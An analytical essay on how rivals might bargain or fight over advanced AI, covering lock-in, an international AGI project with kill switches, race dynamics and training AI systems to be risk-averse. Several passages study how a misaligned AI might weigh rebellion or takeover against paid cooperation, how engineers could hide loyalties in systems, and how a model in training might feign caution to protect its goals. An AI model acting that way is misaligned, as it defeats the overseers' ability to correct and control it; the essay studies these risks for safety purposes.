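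A government would not need all these tools at the start. MacAskill imagines leaders who can secure their power for ten years, use that time to secure another twenty, and then another forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". For this to work, the risk of losing power has to fall at each stage. If leaders had a 90 per cent chance of surviving each stage, they would have only a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten stages, or about 10,000 years, and would almost certainly lose power eventually. If the risk started at 10 per cent and halved at each stage, they would have about an 81 per cent chance of never losing power.

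### Losing with no later round

Permanent control endangers bargaining because the loser cannot wait for another chance. In the earlier example of repeated draws with four-year terms, B accepted a loss because waiting for the next draw was worth 32.6 and fighting was worth 32. If B thinks there is more than about a 2 per cent chance that A will use its first term to lock in its rule, B does better to fight at once. With one-year terms, waiting was worth 38, so B would tolerate a risk of up to about 16 per cent.

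If control of the future is permanent, the losses from a war also look small beside the value of winning, as they do to people who value a holy place over centuries. The bargaining range would stay wide only if the war could damage the whole future, for instance by killing everyone or leaving a hostile third party in control.

The parties might not know when their last chance to contest control of the future has passed. Finnveden and colleagues point out that an institution could become more stable gradually, with no clear moment of lock-in. MacAskill thinks the point of no return could come well before anyone has the technology for permanent control. A side that fears acting too late has a reason to fight early.

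Even people who dislike lock-in might feel they have to attempt it. MacAskill observes that leaving the future open could seem morally reckless because a fascist regime might later take over, and that a fascist would worry just as much about communism or liberal democracy. If both sides reason this way, each will try to entrench itself first, and each will be right to suspect the other of trying to do the same.

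*MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, objects that no power on Earth could rule forever, because it would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years. This is a fair objection to calling such rule "permanent", but it makes little difference to the losing side, because aliens who defeated A would have no obvious reason to restore B.

However, permanence only rules out sharing the prize by taking turns. The parties can still divide territory, subjects and votes, and a permanent division would protect the weaker side's share as well as the stronger side's. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that groups that seriously disagree about values might jointly design AI systems to enforce a compromise. If such systems worked, the technology that makes defeat permanent could also make a settlement permanent.

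### A constitution for more than one set of values

MacAskill describes how a dominant power could make a constitution last indefinitely. It would train an AGI to understand and enforce the constitution, and make sure that all military and police systems obeyed. It would keep copies of the AGI in several places, and reload the original to check whether later versions had stayed faithful. Two countries could do the same with a treaty, if each could verify that the other's military and police systems would obey it.

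Such a treaty might give A 60% of star systems and B the other 40%, let each make its own laws, and ban certain weapons unless both agreed to them. Both would prefer this to war, and since neither would have lost the first round, neither would need a later one.

The treaty would not satisfy A if A wanted to end some practice everywhere and B insisted on continuing it. A clause protecting B's right to continue would be a permanent defeat for A. Under an ordinary treaty, A could at least hope to persuade B's people over the next few centuries, but here B might have designed its people never to change their minds.

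Someone would also have to interpret the text. The drafters could not foresee every machine that might count as a weapon, or say in advance whether a person who made a thousand digital copies of herself should have one vote or a thousand. Finnveden and colleagues propose restarting stored minds as judges, and using several sources of interpretation so that one failure would not corrupt the whole system. But A and B might fight over whose minds to store. If each supplied half the judges, they would need a way to break ties, which is the problem Britain and France had in the New Hebrides.

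A constitution that nobody could amend might preserve a terrible mistake for millions of years. Finnveden and colleagues therefore see merit in an institution that resists every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as voting or moral reflection. It could suppress revolutions and still let the population change the law. But one side might use the amendment procedure to take the other's share.

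Suppose countries A and B share a government in which each person has one vote and amendments need two thirds of the votes. A begins with 60 per cent of the population, so B can block any amendment. If A's population grows by 5 per cent a year and B's by 3 per cent, A will have two thirds of the votes after about 15 years. If A could create digital citizens by copying them, it might reach that share in days. To prevent this, Forethought's note on world government recommends giving each country a fixed share of the votes. The note acknowledges that these shares could eventually become very disproportionate to population, so fixing them protects the original bargain but disadvantages people born later.

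Another approach is to leave most questions open. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) uses the term "viatopia" for a state from which society can guide itself towards a near-best outcome, whatever that turns out to be. He thinks it would probably have very little existential risk, many flourishing moral views and many possible futures still available. This would give rivals later chances to contest the outcome, which lock-in would remove. But stopping a faction from closing off the options early takes supreme authority, and the parties would still have to agree on who should hold it.

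### Who would control a shared AGI project?

Some proposals would have governments share authority over AGI before anyone builds it. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes an international body with the sole right to develop advanced AI. Its member states would enforce a global moratorium on all other advanced AI development.

According to Forethought's note on world government, the board governing a project to build AGI would probably have the final say over what the AGI was for. If the AGI then improved so quickly that the project gained a decisive strategic advantage, the board could become a world government without anyone having planned it. MacAskill and Hadshar think this possibility makes it more desirable for several democratic governments to run the project together, since each could resist if another became authoritarian.

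Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turns the idea into a draft treaty, modelled on Intelsat, an international organisation set up to run communications satellites. The United States would own 52 per cent of the project, and eight other founding members (Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) would own 15 per cent between them. Countries that kept to certain rules, such as not training the most powerful models without permission, would share another 10 per cent. Companies and other countries could buy the remaining 23 per cent.

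Votes would be proportional to ownership, and most decisions would need a simple majority. As majority owner, the United States could make these decisions alone, and none could pass without its support. Major decisions, such as setting the AI's goals, releasing a model or changing the treaty, would need two thirds of the votes and the consent of two thirds of the founding members, so any four founders could block one.

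The two-thirds voting requirement may restrain the United States less than it seems to. Companies could buy shares but not vote. If they bought the whole 23 per cent and the project counted only countries' votes, the United States would have 52 votes out of 77, or 67.5 per cent. It would then need the other founders only because of the separate rule about their consent.

The plan also includes physical safeguards in case the United States tried to take over the project after creating AGI. Half the computing power would be in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If technically feasible, the project would encrypt each model and distribute the parts among the founders, so that nobody could unlock the model without two thirds of them.

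These safeguards would give the partners the most power to stop a takeover before the project succeeded, when there would be the least to gain from one. To use a model, the project would have to unlock it somewhere, perhaps on American soil, and anyone who controlled the building might be able to copy it. A kill switch would also do little once the AGI had designed weapons or software that ran elsewhere.

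The plan would contract development out to one or more AI companies, and a company that did the technical work might also capture the project. The plan's draft treaty includes suggested rules to prevent the AI from being loyal to any one country or person, but the members would need a way to detect a loyalty that engineers had hidden in the system. MacAskill and Hadshar similarly worry that in private development, a chief executive might outwit or ignore the board and become a dictator in practice.

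Shared control could also lead to deadlock. MacAskill prefers his plan to a project led by the United Nations partly because the Security Council might reach a stalemate, but four reluctant founders could reach one too. Deadlock is the safer outcome when members are deciding whether to release a dangerous model, but it is more dangerous when a rival is catching up. MacAskill's main doubts about the plan include slow and poor decisions, concentration of power, and how unusual the arrangement would be.

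Countries outside the founding group might see the project as the seizure of power that it is meant to prevent. The draft proposes inviting China to join, but not as a founder. Countries that followed the rules without joining would receive some of the profits, limited access to the models, a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty, and a fair share of newly valuable resources. These countries would have to trust the project to keep making these side payments after they could no longer threaten it.

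MacAskill and Hadshar defend the project's narrow membership by counting the people it represents. Going from one ruler to a hundred million represented citizens increases that number by eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to the whole world adds only about one more. This comparison is reasonable for thinking about moral diversity but less useful for predicting conflict, because one excluded country with nuclear weapons could start a war however many people the project represented.

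*Open global investment as a governance model for AGI* recommends open investment within a framework that a government defines, with international agreements added where feasible. It claims this would be more practical than a body like Intelsat, especially if AGI arrives soon. Investors around the world could share the profits, but their shares would not give them supreme authority, which the government that set the framework might keep for itself.

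Forethought calls its plan tentative, and *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes most of the work as a line of research that Forethought does not currently plan to continue. The draft treaty is also temporary. Members would have to agree on permanent arrangements within five years of the creation of AGI, or by 2045 if that came first. The prospect of a second negotiation makes the first agreement easier for weaker members to accept. But the United States might be much stronger by then and, like A after it gained the hill, could demand far more than it had accepted the first time.

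## Does the first to reach advanced AI take everything?

Members of a shared AGI project would worry less about a second negotiation if the first country to build AGI gained only a modest advantage. Many people expect that country to gain everything, and this belief can start a fight even if it is false. Suppose that in the running example B trails A. If A reaches AGI first but cannot use it to dominate, B still ends up with 40, while fighting now is worth only 32 to B. But B will attack if it sees more than a 20 per cent chance that A would dominate and leave it with nothing.

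### How could a small lead become a total one?

If AI systems speed up AI research, the developer with the best system may also improve its systems fastest. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that even small differences in developers' technical skill could then turn into large differences in power.

A leading country might also increase its lead through economic growth, without attacking anyone. Countries that grow at the same rate keep the same relative sizes. But Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) argues that AGI could make growth speed up as an economy gets bigger, because a country could spend its output on more machine labour, which would produce more output. In the simplest version of this argument, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. The table shows what happens if A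 starts with an output of 60 and a growth rate of 3.3 per cent a year, and B starts with an output of 40 and a growth rate of 2.2 per cent.

| Years from the start | A's output | B's output | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 20 | 180 | 72 | 71% |
| 27 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 29.7 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

A's output would become infinite in year 30, so the formula can't hold forever. Under this formula, the gap opens late. A gains only 11 percentage points in the first 20 years, and most of B's decline comes in the last decade.

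The leader could then make its advantage permanent by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth. Suppose a country produces 90 per cent of the world's output because its technology is ahead. Other countries would eventually catch up once it had nothing left to invent. But if it had already taken 90 per cent of the solar system's resources, they would have only a tenth of the energy even with the same technology. Forethought leaves open whether a country with 60 per cent of output could seize much more than 60 per cent of those resources. It also leaves aside whether other countries would go to war to prevent such a seizure.

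### Why might rivals keep up?

Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the others, because countries that trade grow together. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so if everyone had the same AI, the countries producing the other three quarters could form a trading bloc and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest. Forethought thinks the United States could reach that share, since a rise like Britain's during the Industrial Revolution would take it to about 70 per cent. The United States and its allies already have more than half.

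No country makes everything it needs, so a sudden end to trade might cut output everywhere by two thirds. But a leader that began with more than half of world output would still have more than half. If its economy later doubled every few weeks, it could make up the loss quickly.

Copying is a more serious obstacle. The leader has to invent each technology, while others can buy it, take it apart or steal it. Even OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model made similar systems easier to build. AI companies would also want customers abroad. An American system might direct German workers in German factories to build robots, and those robots would build more robots in Germany. Forethought concludes that a leader could probably outgrow the rest of the world only through a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology spreading, and is unsure whether anyone would make that effort. A small group that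 had seized power or allies extending today's export controls on chips might do so.

Official American policy is partly at odds with such an effort. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, which let some countries pull far ahead, and describes the government's plans for American dominance in AI. Those plans include exporting technology, which would help other countries catch up. But a rival that noticed only the word "dominance" could still conclude it was running out of time.

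Members of a dominant bloc would also have reason to worry about each other. If 51 of 100 equal partners outgrow the other 49, 26 of the 51 could then do the same to the remaining 25. Any member who expects to be among those 25 should oppose leaving the 49 behind in the first place. This worry protects outsiders less if a shared ideology or a binding promise holds the bloc together, and not at all if the leader is a single country whose government can stop its regions from breaking away.

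A single company would find it even harder to overtake the rest of the world. Forethought imagines a company with $1 trillion of factories and robots and a monopoly on the best AI, while the rest of the world has $400 trillion of physical capital. To overtake everyone in nine months, the company would have to double its capital every month. At Forethought's original estimate of about one doubling a year after AGI, it would have only $1.7 trillion after nine months. Forethought later came to think faster doubling was more plausible, because AI might improve a great deal before the company started building.

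### Racing for a prize that only the winner keeps

A winner-take-all prize also encourages developers to take risks with safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team has a random capability between 0 and *µ* and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works instead of causing a disaster.

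In the model, a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it and 1 − *e* to each of the others, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. When *e* is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. When *e* is 0.5, the loser gets half as much as the winner.

Suppose teams A and B both know that A is ahead by 0.2 in capability. To catch up, B must set its safety level 0.2 below A's. If A's level is *s*, B can expect *s* − 0.2 from overtaking and *s*(1 − *e*) from letting A win, where 1 − *e* is the loser's payoff as a share of the winner's. B therefore has a reason to overtake whenever *s* is above 0.2/*e*. If the loser gets nothing, A must keep its safety level down to 0.2 to stay ahead, which means an 80 per cent chance of disaster. If the loser gets half as much as the winner, A can raise its safety level to 0.4. If the loser gets three quarters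 as much, A can raise it to 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls to 20 per cent.

When *n* teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, a team that slightly lowers its safety becomes more likely to win, which is worth *se* more than losing. But it also adds to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. These effects balance at a safety level of *s* = *µ*/(*en*). If that figure is above 1, teams choose full safety. The table gives the chance of disaster when *µ* is 1, meaning that dropping all precautions helps a team as much as going from the lowest capability to the highest.

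| What each team knows | 2 teams, loser gets nothing | 2 teams, loser gets half as much | 5 teams, losers get nothing | 5 teams, losers each get half as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 80% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% | 83% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% | 83% | 67% |

Two teams could produce the results in the second column by agreeing that the winner keeps two thirds of the prize and the loser gets one third. With five teams, the winner would have to keep only a third and give each of the other four a sixth. As the number of teams grows, the winner gives up more by sharing, and sharing reduces the risk less.

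Teams decide how careful to be based on what they believe will happen if they lose. If two teams with no information wrongly believe the loser will get nothing, they run a 50 per cent risk of disaster. They would have been fully careful if they had understood the prize correctly.

These percentages depend heavily on *µ*. If *µ* were 2 instead of 1, skill would matter more than cutting corners, and two teams with no information would take no risks even for a winner-take-all prize. The model also assumes that a disaster hurts everyone equally and that no team can attack a rival. A team that could might prefer sabotaging a rival to lowering its own safety.

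### How long do leads last?

Recent leads in AI have been short. Epoch AI combines many test results into the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, and Epoch AI found that no later model had led for much more than three months. According to The Decoder article *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead changed hands 17 times after February 2024, and the median model led for about seven weeks.

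This count exaggerates the turnover between companies because a company can overtake its own model, as when OpenAI's o1 replaced o1-mini in Epoch AI's list of record-setting reasoning models. Epoch AI also found that every leading model since 2023 was American and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. So the evidence against one company pulling too far ahead to catch is stronger than the evidence against one country doing so.

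Outsiders can also get close to the frontier using models that anyone can download. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months, or 8 ECI points. The frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace 8 points would take nearly seven months. By either measure, the lag is under a year.

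The index can't show how far ahead a company is with a model it has not yet released. In September 2026 Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding agent Codex, called GPT-6 Astra probably OpenAI's biggest competitive advantage, when it was not yet generally available outside the company. He wrote that it had let his team bring some plans forward by six months, in a post reproduced in *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026). This is one manager's claim about his own product, but it suggests that public rankings understate the leader's advantage. A highly ranked model isn't necessarily the most useful one, either. In *AI #197*, the commentator Zvi described the later GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model but still did most of his work with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

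### Has AI research begun to feed on itself?

Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would keep speeding up without any more researchers or computing power. In their model this happens when the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

1. The return to research, which they put at 1, because algorithms became about three times as efficient each year while the inputs to research also roughly tripled.
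2. The response of capability to better algorithms, which they put at 6.5 on a scale based on the ECI.
3. The extra research effort that developers get from each additional ECI point, which nobody has measured well.

The third number would therefore have to be at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent per point. As a rough check, they use a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Anthropic's models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when the productivity benefit was not clearly above zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a more than ninefold gain.

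They think the fourfold figure is probably too high, which makes the shortfall larger. But the threshold is also uncertain. They cite an estimate that algorithms have been improving tenfold a year, counting every stage of training. With that figure and the others unchanged, the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, which AI research would already have passed. The calculation is better evidence that the feedback is now strong enough to watch closely than that it is safely below the threshold.

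Even if research began to accelerate by itself, it might soon slow down. Suppose training a model has two stages that each use 50 units of computing power, and AI reduces the computing power needed for one of them by a factor of 100. The total falls only from 100 to 50.5, and further gains would depend on the other stage. Shortages of data or of computing power for experiments could limit progress in a similar way. AI might also get much better at tasks that are easy to check, such as coding and mathematics, without becoming equally good at running factories or armies.

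The laboratories' own figures show how quickly their work is changing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were doing 3.1 days of work for each day worked by a person, according to Liberty. When Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers, Claude Mythos Preview made the better decision 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for models from 2025.

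Most of these figures measure activity, and a laboratory can run many more experiments without learning proportionately more. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) says the agents still perform unevenly. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that OpenAI's internal data undercut forecasts of a very fast takeoff. Between June and October, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's agents could complete 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly than those forecasts implied.

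Rivals may not be able to tell when the feedback from AI improving AI becomes strong enough to sustain itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of this feedback to the reproduction number of an epidemic. Above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one in the next generation of systems. The number can pass 1 before progress visibly speeds up, so a government that waited for visible acceleration might act too late. Progress can also be rapid while the number is still below 1, so a government that treated every fast year as proof might attack because of a false alarm.

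### What could a lead of a few weeks mean later?

The same lead in months means a larger lead in capability when progress is faster. At 14 ECI points a year, a country seven months behind trails by about 8 points. If progress became ten times as fast, it would trail by about 82 points.

The outcome then depends on how long the fast period lasts compared with the lead. Suppose A is seven weeks ahead of B and both follow the same path. If the fast period lasts three years, B enters it while A is still near the beginning, and A is never more than seven weeks ahead. If it lasts three weeks, A finishes before B starts. B could still catch up seven weeks later if nothing stopped it, so A would have to use that time to disable B or seize something B could not take back. B might not be able to shorten the delay by copying A, because spies and defecting employees work at human speed.

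The lead has changed often since 2024, but those changes happened when feedback was weaker, so they don't show that a later lead would be harmless. If the top model changes about every seven weeks, no developer, including today's leader, can be confident of being ahead when a fast period begins. That uncertainty gives every developer a reason to insure itself against losing.

### Promises to share the gains

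In 2020, researchers connected with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed a "windfall clause", under which AI companies would promise to give away a large part of any future profits that equaled a substantial share of the world's output. Making the promise would cost a company little, because such profits were unlikely.

A windfall clause would slow a race only if the money went to the losing teams or to something they value. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams compare what they get from winning with what they get from losing, so a team that would get nothing if it lost has the same reason to cut corners whether the winner keeps all its profits or half of them. Rival companies could arrange for the loser to benefit by each giving the other a third of its shares before the race is decided, although competition authorities might object.

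Each team also has to believe that the other would keep its promise to share. Suppose two teams with no information agree that the winner will give the loser a third of the prize. If both are sure the other would share, neither takes any risk. If each intends to share but thinks there is only a 50 per cent chance that the other would, the chance of disaster rises to 33 per cent.

OpenAI has changed one such promise. In 2019 it limited its first investors' returns to 100 times what they had put in, and anything above that was to go to its non-profit parent. In 2025 it dropped the limit and instead gave the non-profit about a quarter of the company. OpenAI's 2018 charter also promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before it did. Keeping this promise would reduce the pressure to race more directly than a payment would,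 but OpenAI would decide for itself when a rival qualified.

Payments do little to reassure a state that fears domination more than poverty. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims or merging projects. A state that merged its project with a rival's would have some say over how the AI was used, as well as a share of the income. The two states would have to agree to merge before either knew it was going to win, because a state that is sure of victory has little reason to accept a partner.

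## When would dividing cosmic resources satisfy both sides?

A party that loses the race to advanced AI might accept a small part of space if that part were enough for its purposes. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars, so even 1 per cent of it would contain at least a billion. Very fast spacecraft could probably also reach billions of other galaxies before the expansion of the universe carried them out of range, though slower craft would reach far fewer.

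Whether this abundance prevents a war depends on how the parties value resources. A party with resource-satiable values, such as an AI system whose only aim is to preserve Earth's wildlife, needs just a small share to get almost everything it wants. For a party with resource-linear values, each further unit is worth as much as the last. Examples are an AI system that wants as many paperclips as possible and a person who wants as many happy lives as possible. For a party with all-or-nothing values, such as one that wants to end some practice everywhere, a partial share is worth little or nothing.

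### Three ways to divide a galaxy

Suppose A and B are equally likely to win a war for the Milky Way. The war would destroy 1 per cent of the stars, and the winner would get the rest.

In the first case, A needs only 1 per cent of the stars and values each one equally up to that point. B values every star equally, however many it has. War gives A an even chance of getting all it wants, so A would find an agreement giving it half of 1 per cent just as good as fighting. B expects 49.5 per cent from war. If A takes 1 per cent and B takes 99, A is certain to get everything it wants and B gets twice what it could expect from fighting.

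Any split that gives A between 0.5 and 50.5 per cent is better for both sides than war. A therefore has a reason to hide how little it needs. If B knew, it might offer barely more than 0.5 per cent, but if B believed that A valued resources linearly, A could hold out for about half. This bluff could end in war, even though the splits both sides prefer to war span half the galaxy.

In the second case, both parties value resources linearly. Each expects 49.5 per cent from war, so both would accept any split that gives each side between 49.5 and 50.5 per cent. That leaves little room for error. If each side put its own chance of winning at 51 per cent, each would demand about 50.5 per cent, and no split would satisfy both. An equal split would also fail if either side thought there was more than a 1 per cent chance that the other would break the deal and leave it with nothing.

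However, each party's gain from an equal split is half of 1 per cent, or 500 million stars. A linear party cares about every one of them, so it would be willing to spend a great deal on inspectors, negotiators and anything else that made the deal safer.

In the third case, both parties count any share below 90 per cent as worthless and value larger shares at their full size. No split gives both 90 per cent. War is worth 49.5 to each, because each has an even chance of winning 99 per cent of the stars. A lottery for the whole galaxy with equal odds is worth 50, so a lottery is the only kind of agreement that both prefer to fighting. If they valued 90 per cent as highly as 100, even the lottery would be no better than war, because the winner would place no value on the stars that the war destroyed. But if war destroyed more than a tenth of the stars, victory would be worthless and neither side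 would gain by fighting.

The table shows which shares for A would make both sides prefer a split to war.

| | B needs only 1% | B is linear | B needs at least 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A needs only 1%** | 0.5% to 99.5% | 0.5% to 50.5% | 0.5% to 10% |
| **A is linear** | 49.5% to 99.5% | 49.5% to 50.5% | None |
| **A needs at least 90%** | 90% to 99.5% | None | None |

A party with all-or-nothing preferences can still divide the galaxy with a rival that needs very little. The galaxy becomes indivisible if the rival values each additional star equally, because it would refuse a tenth of the stars when it could expect nearly half from a war.

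When war destroys so little, values much less extreme than these can also rule out a split. Suppose A and B value a share not by its square, as in the earlier example, but by its size raised to the power 1.02, which is almost linear. Each would need about 50.2 per cent to do as well as by fighting, and no split could give them both that much.

### Could developers make AI systems easier to satisfy?

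How a party values additional resources also determines its attitude to risk. A party that needs only 1 per cent of the stars would rather have that for certain than gamble on getting them all, while a party that values resources linearly cares only about the average amount it would get. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by the philosopher Elliott Thornley and MacAskill, proposes that developers train AI systems to be risk-averse in resources, so that each extra dollar or computer matters less to them than the one before. A deal with a misaligned system, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, would then require a smaller payment.

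Suppose a misaligned system values resources linearly and thinks it has a 50 per cent chance of taking over the universe. To make cooperation more attractive than rebellion, people would have to offer it more than half the universe. They would lose most of what they wanted to protect, those resources might help the system seize the rest, and the system might not believe such a large offer.

Forethought recommends a form of caution that economists call constant absolute risk aversion (CARA). The system values a level of wealth *w* according to the function

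*u*(*w*) = 1 − *e*^(−*αw*)

where *w* includes the present value of all its future payments and *α* sets how quickly extra wealth stops mattering. Having nothing is worth 0, and no amount of wealth is worth more than 1. If *α* is 0.01 and wealth is in dollars, $100 is worth 0.63, $394 is worth 0.98 and the whole universe is worth practically 1.

Suppose the system thinks that a rebellion has a 50 per cent chance of success and would leave it with nothing if it failed. It also thinks there is a 51 per cent chance that people would keep a promise to pay it for cooperating. Rebellion is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Cooperation for a payment of *x* dollars is worth 0.51 × (1 − *e*^(−0.01*x*)), which passes 0.5 when *x* is a little over 393, so an offer of $394 is enough. If the system discounts future payments by 10 per cent a year, that is a wage of about 10 cents a day.

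More generally, if rebellion succeeds with probability *p* and payment arrives with probability *q*, the payment must be more than −ln(1 − *p*/*q*)/*α*. Raising the chance of payment from 51 to 60 per cent cuts the minimum payment from $394 to about $179. If *q* is no higher than *p*, no payment is enough. So the system cares much more about whether people will keep their promise than how much they promise, and a rival could not win it over with a bigger offer that it trusted less.

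Under constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), a system's willingness to take a given gamble stays the same as it gets richer. Extra wealth shrinks the value of every further dollar by the same proportion, so the system ranks gambles in the same order whether it has $10 or $1 million. Forethought points out that no other kind of risk aversion has this feature.

Developers would not need to set *α* exactly. A system with an *α* 10,000 times smaller would be almost indifferent to risk when the stakes were around $1,000, but people could still buy its cooperation for about $3.94 million. Too large an *α* would also be a problem, because it would make the system too cautious. If *α* were 1, the system would prefer a 99 per cent chance of stealing $10 to a 51 per cent chance of earning $394. With an *α* of 0.01, it would prefer the chance of earning $394.

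A system like this might settle for almost nothing when negotiating for someone else if it were as cautious with their share of the galaxy as with its own money. Forethought answers that the caution applies only to resources the system itself controls. Hedge funds already use pay to encourage traders who are careful with their own savings to take risks with the fund's money, and developers could give AI systems similar incentives.

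### What if the system is almost sure to win?

A system that gave rebellion a 99 per cent chance of success would still cooperate for about $461 if it were certain of being paid. If it thought the chance of being paid was 98 per cent, it would rebel no matter how much people offered. Forethought accepts this limit but expects weaker systems to come first, including the same system partway through training. Those systems would be less confident that rebellion would succeed, partly because an apparent chance to take over might be a test. People could pay them to reveal their real goals or to help align their successors.

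But a cautious system might cooperate only until it was strong enough to be nearly sure of winning. The payments would then have delayed a conflict. The delay could be very valuable if people used it to learn how to build systems they could trust, but worth little if they used it to build stronger systems of the same kind.

CARA also makes a system extremely averse to bad outcomes, because the utility function has an upper limit but no lower one. Forethought gives the example of a system that wants blue paperclips and hates red ones, and applies the same function to the number of blue paperclips minus the number of red ones. A difference of −2,000 has a utility of about −485 million, while no difference has a utility above 1. The system would therefore give up a near-certainty of unlimited blue paperclips to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones.

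Forethought argues that such a system might not seize power to prevent a disaster, because it would care almost as much about softening a disaster as about preventing it, and could use its wages to soften one. In a version of the earlier example with a 20 per cent risk of disaster, successful rebellion removes the risk, but rebellion fails half the time, leaving a 10 per cent chance of a disaster that nothing softens. Cooperation leaves the 20 per cent risk in place, but the system would be unpaid in only 49 per cent of disasters, so the chance of an unsoftened disaster is 9.8 per cent. The system therefore cooperates, but only because it expects its wages to be useful in a disaster. If it did not expect this, its fear of disaster would be a reason to rebel.

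### Can training produce this kind of caution?

Today's AI models differ widely in their attitudes to risk. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) had models choose between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a smaller amount for certain. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 valued the gamble at about 7.6 tokens, GPT-5.1 at 9.3, and GPT-5.6 at 9.5, which the researchers count as fully risk-neutral. They think newer models more often calculate which option yields more tokens on average. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was more cautious, and Claude Opus 5.5 was more cautious still and often refused to choose.

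The trend towards risk neutrality is therefore not inevitable. *AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025) studied 50 models and found that training them to be harmless, helpful and honest made them more risk-averse. This is compatible with newer models being more risk-neutral, since other changes between generations could offset the effect. We can't infer much from either result about how a system would bargain over a galaxy. Mikaelson and colleagues warn that a model's answers to questions about lotteries may not predict what it does when it acts on its own.

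Forethought suggests several ways to train for caution directly. Developers could describe it in the document that sets out how a model should behave, train the model on texts that portray AI systems as risk-averse, reward cautious answers to hypothetical questions, or adjust the model's internal activity while it runs. Two more ambitious methods would use real payments. In the first, the model chooses between real lotteries, such as $4 for certain or an even chance of $10, and keeps its winnings to spend as it likes, subject to safety checks. In the second, developers pay the model during its ordinary training, using a formula that makes the highest-reward behaviour also the best choice for a system with the intended level of caution.

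A system that always chose the certain payment in such a lottery would have learned the wrong rule, because the right choice depends on the amounts. With an *α* of 0.01, the system should prefer an even chance of $10 to a certain $4, but a certain $40 to an even chance of $100.

Developers can't offer a model real chances to take over the world, so they have to hope that caution learned with small prizes carries over to enormous ones. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* by training a small model, Qwen3-8B, on low-stakes hypothetical gambles and then asking it about astronomically large ones. Before training, it chose the safe option about 2 per cent of the time. Training on worked examples raised this to about 70 per cent, training on pairs of better and worse answers to 52 per cent, and adjusting the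 model's internal activity to 39 per cent.

This is a large improvement, but the best-trained models still failed to choose the safe option about three times in ten. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the method isn't yet consistent enough to be a reliable failsafe.

In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) instead gave a model a written description of a cautious agent with an *α* of 0.01, then trained a copy to respond the same way without the description. They did this with two Qwen models and two of Google's Gemma models, and compared the results with models trained on the benchmark's own questions.

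When the researchers changed the format of the questions, for instance by removing the list of options or asking the model to act through a software tool, the best character-trained Qwen models made the intended choice 90 and 95 per cent of the time, compared with 46 to 57 per cent for the models trained on the benchmark's questions. But on Gemma, the older methods did as well or better. The larger Gemma model also became too cautious, turning down every favourable gamble in one test. All four models developed a stronger preference for immediate rewards, which might make them less willing to wait for deferred payments.

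All these tests used hypothetical prizes. A system that already wanted vast resources and understood that it was in training might give cautious answers so that developers wouldn't change its goals. Forethought hopes to avoid this by teaching caution early, before a system understands its situation well enough to pretend.

### Would a much bigger pie make rivals less greedy?

The engineer Eric Drexler argues in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* that even without special training, rivals might become less greedy if they expected to become vastly richer. He assumes logarithmic utility, which means every doubling of a party's resources is worth the same to it.

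Suppose A and B each have half of today's resources, and new technology will multiply the total. A can agree to take half of the new total, or try to seize 90 per cent and risk ending up with only what it has today. The table measures A's gains in powers of ten, so a tenfold increase counts as 1.

| Growth in total resources | A's gain from half | A's gain from 90% | Chance of success A needs before it tries for 90% |
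|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.18 | 0.43 | 41% |
| 10 times | 1.00 | 1.26 | 80% |
| 1,000 times | 3.00 | 3.26 | 92% |

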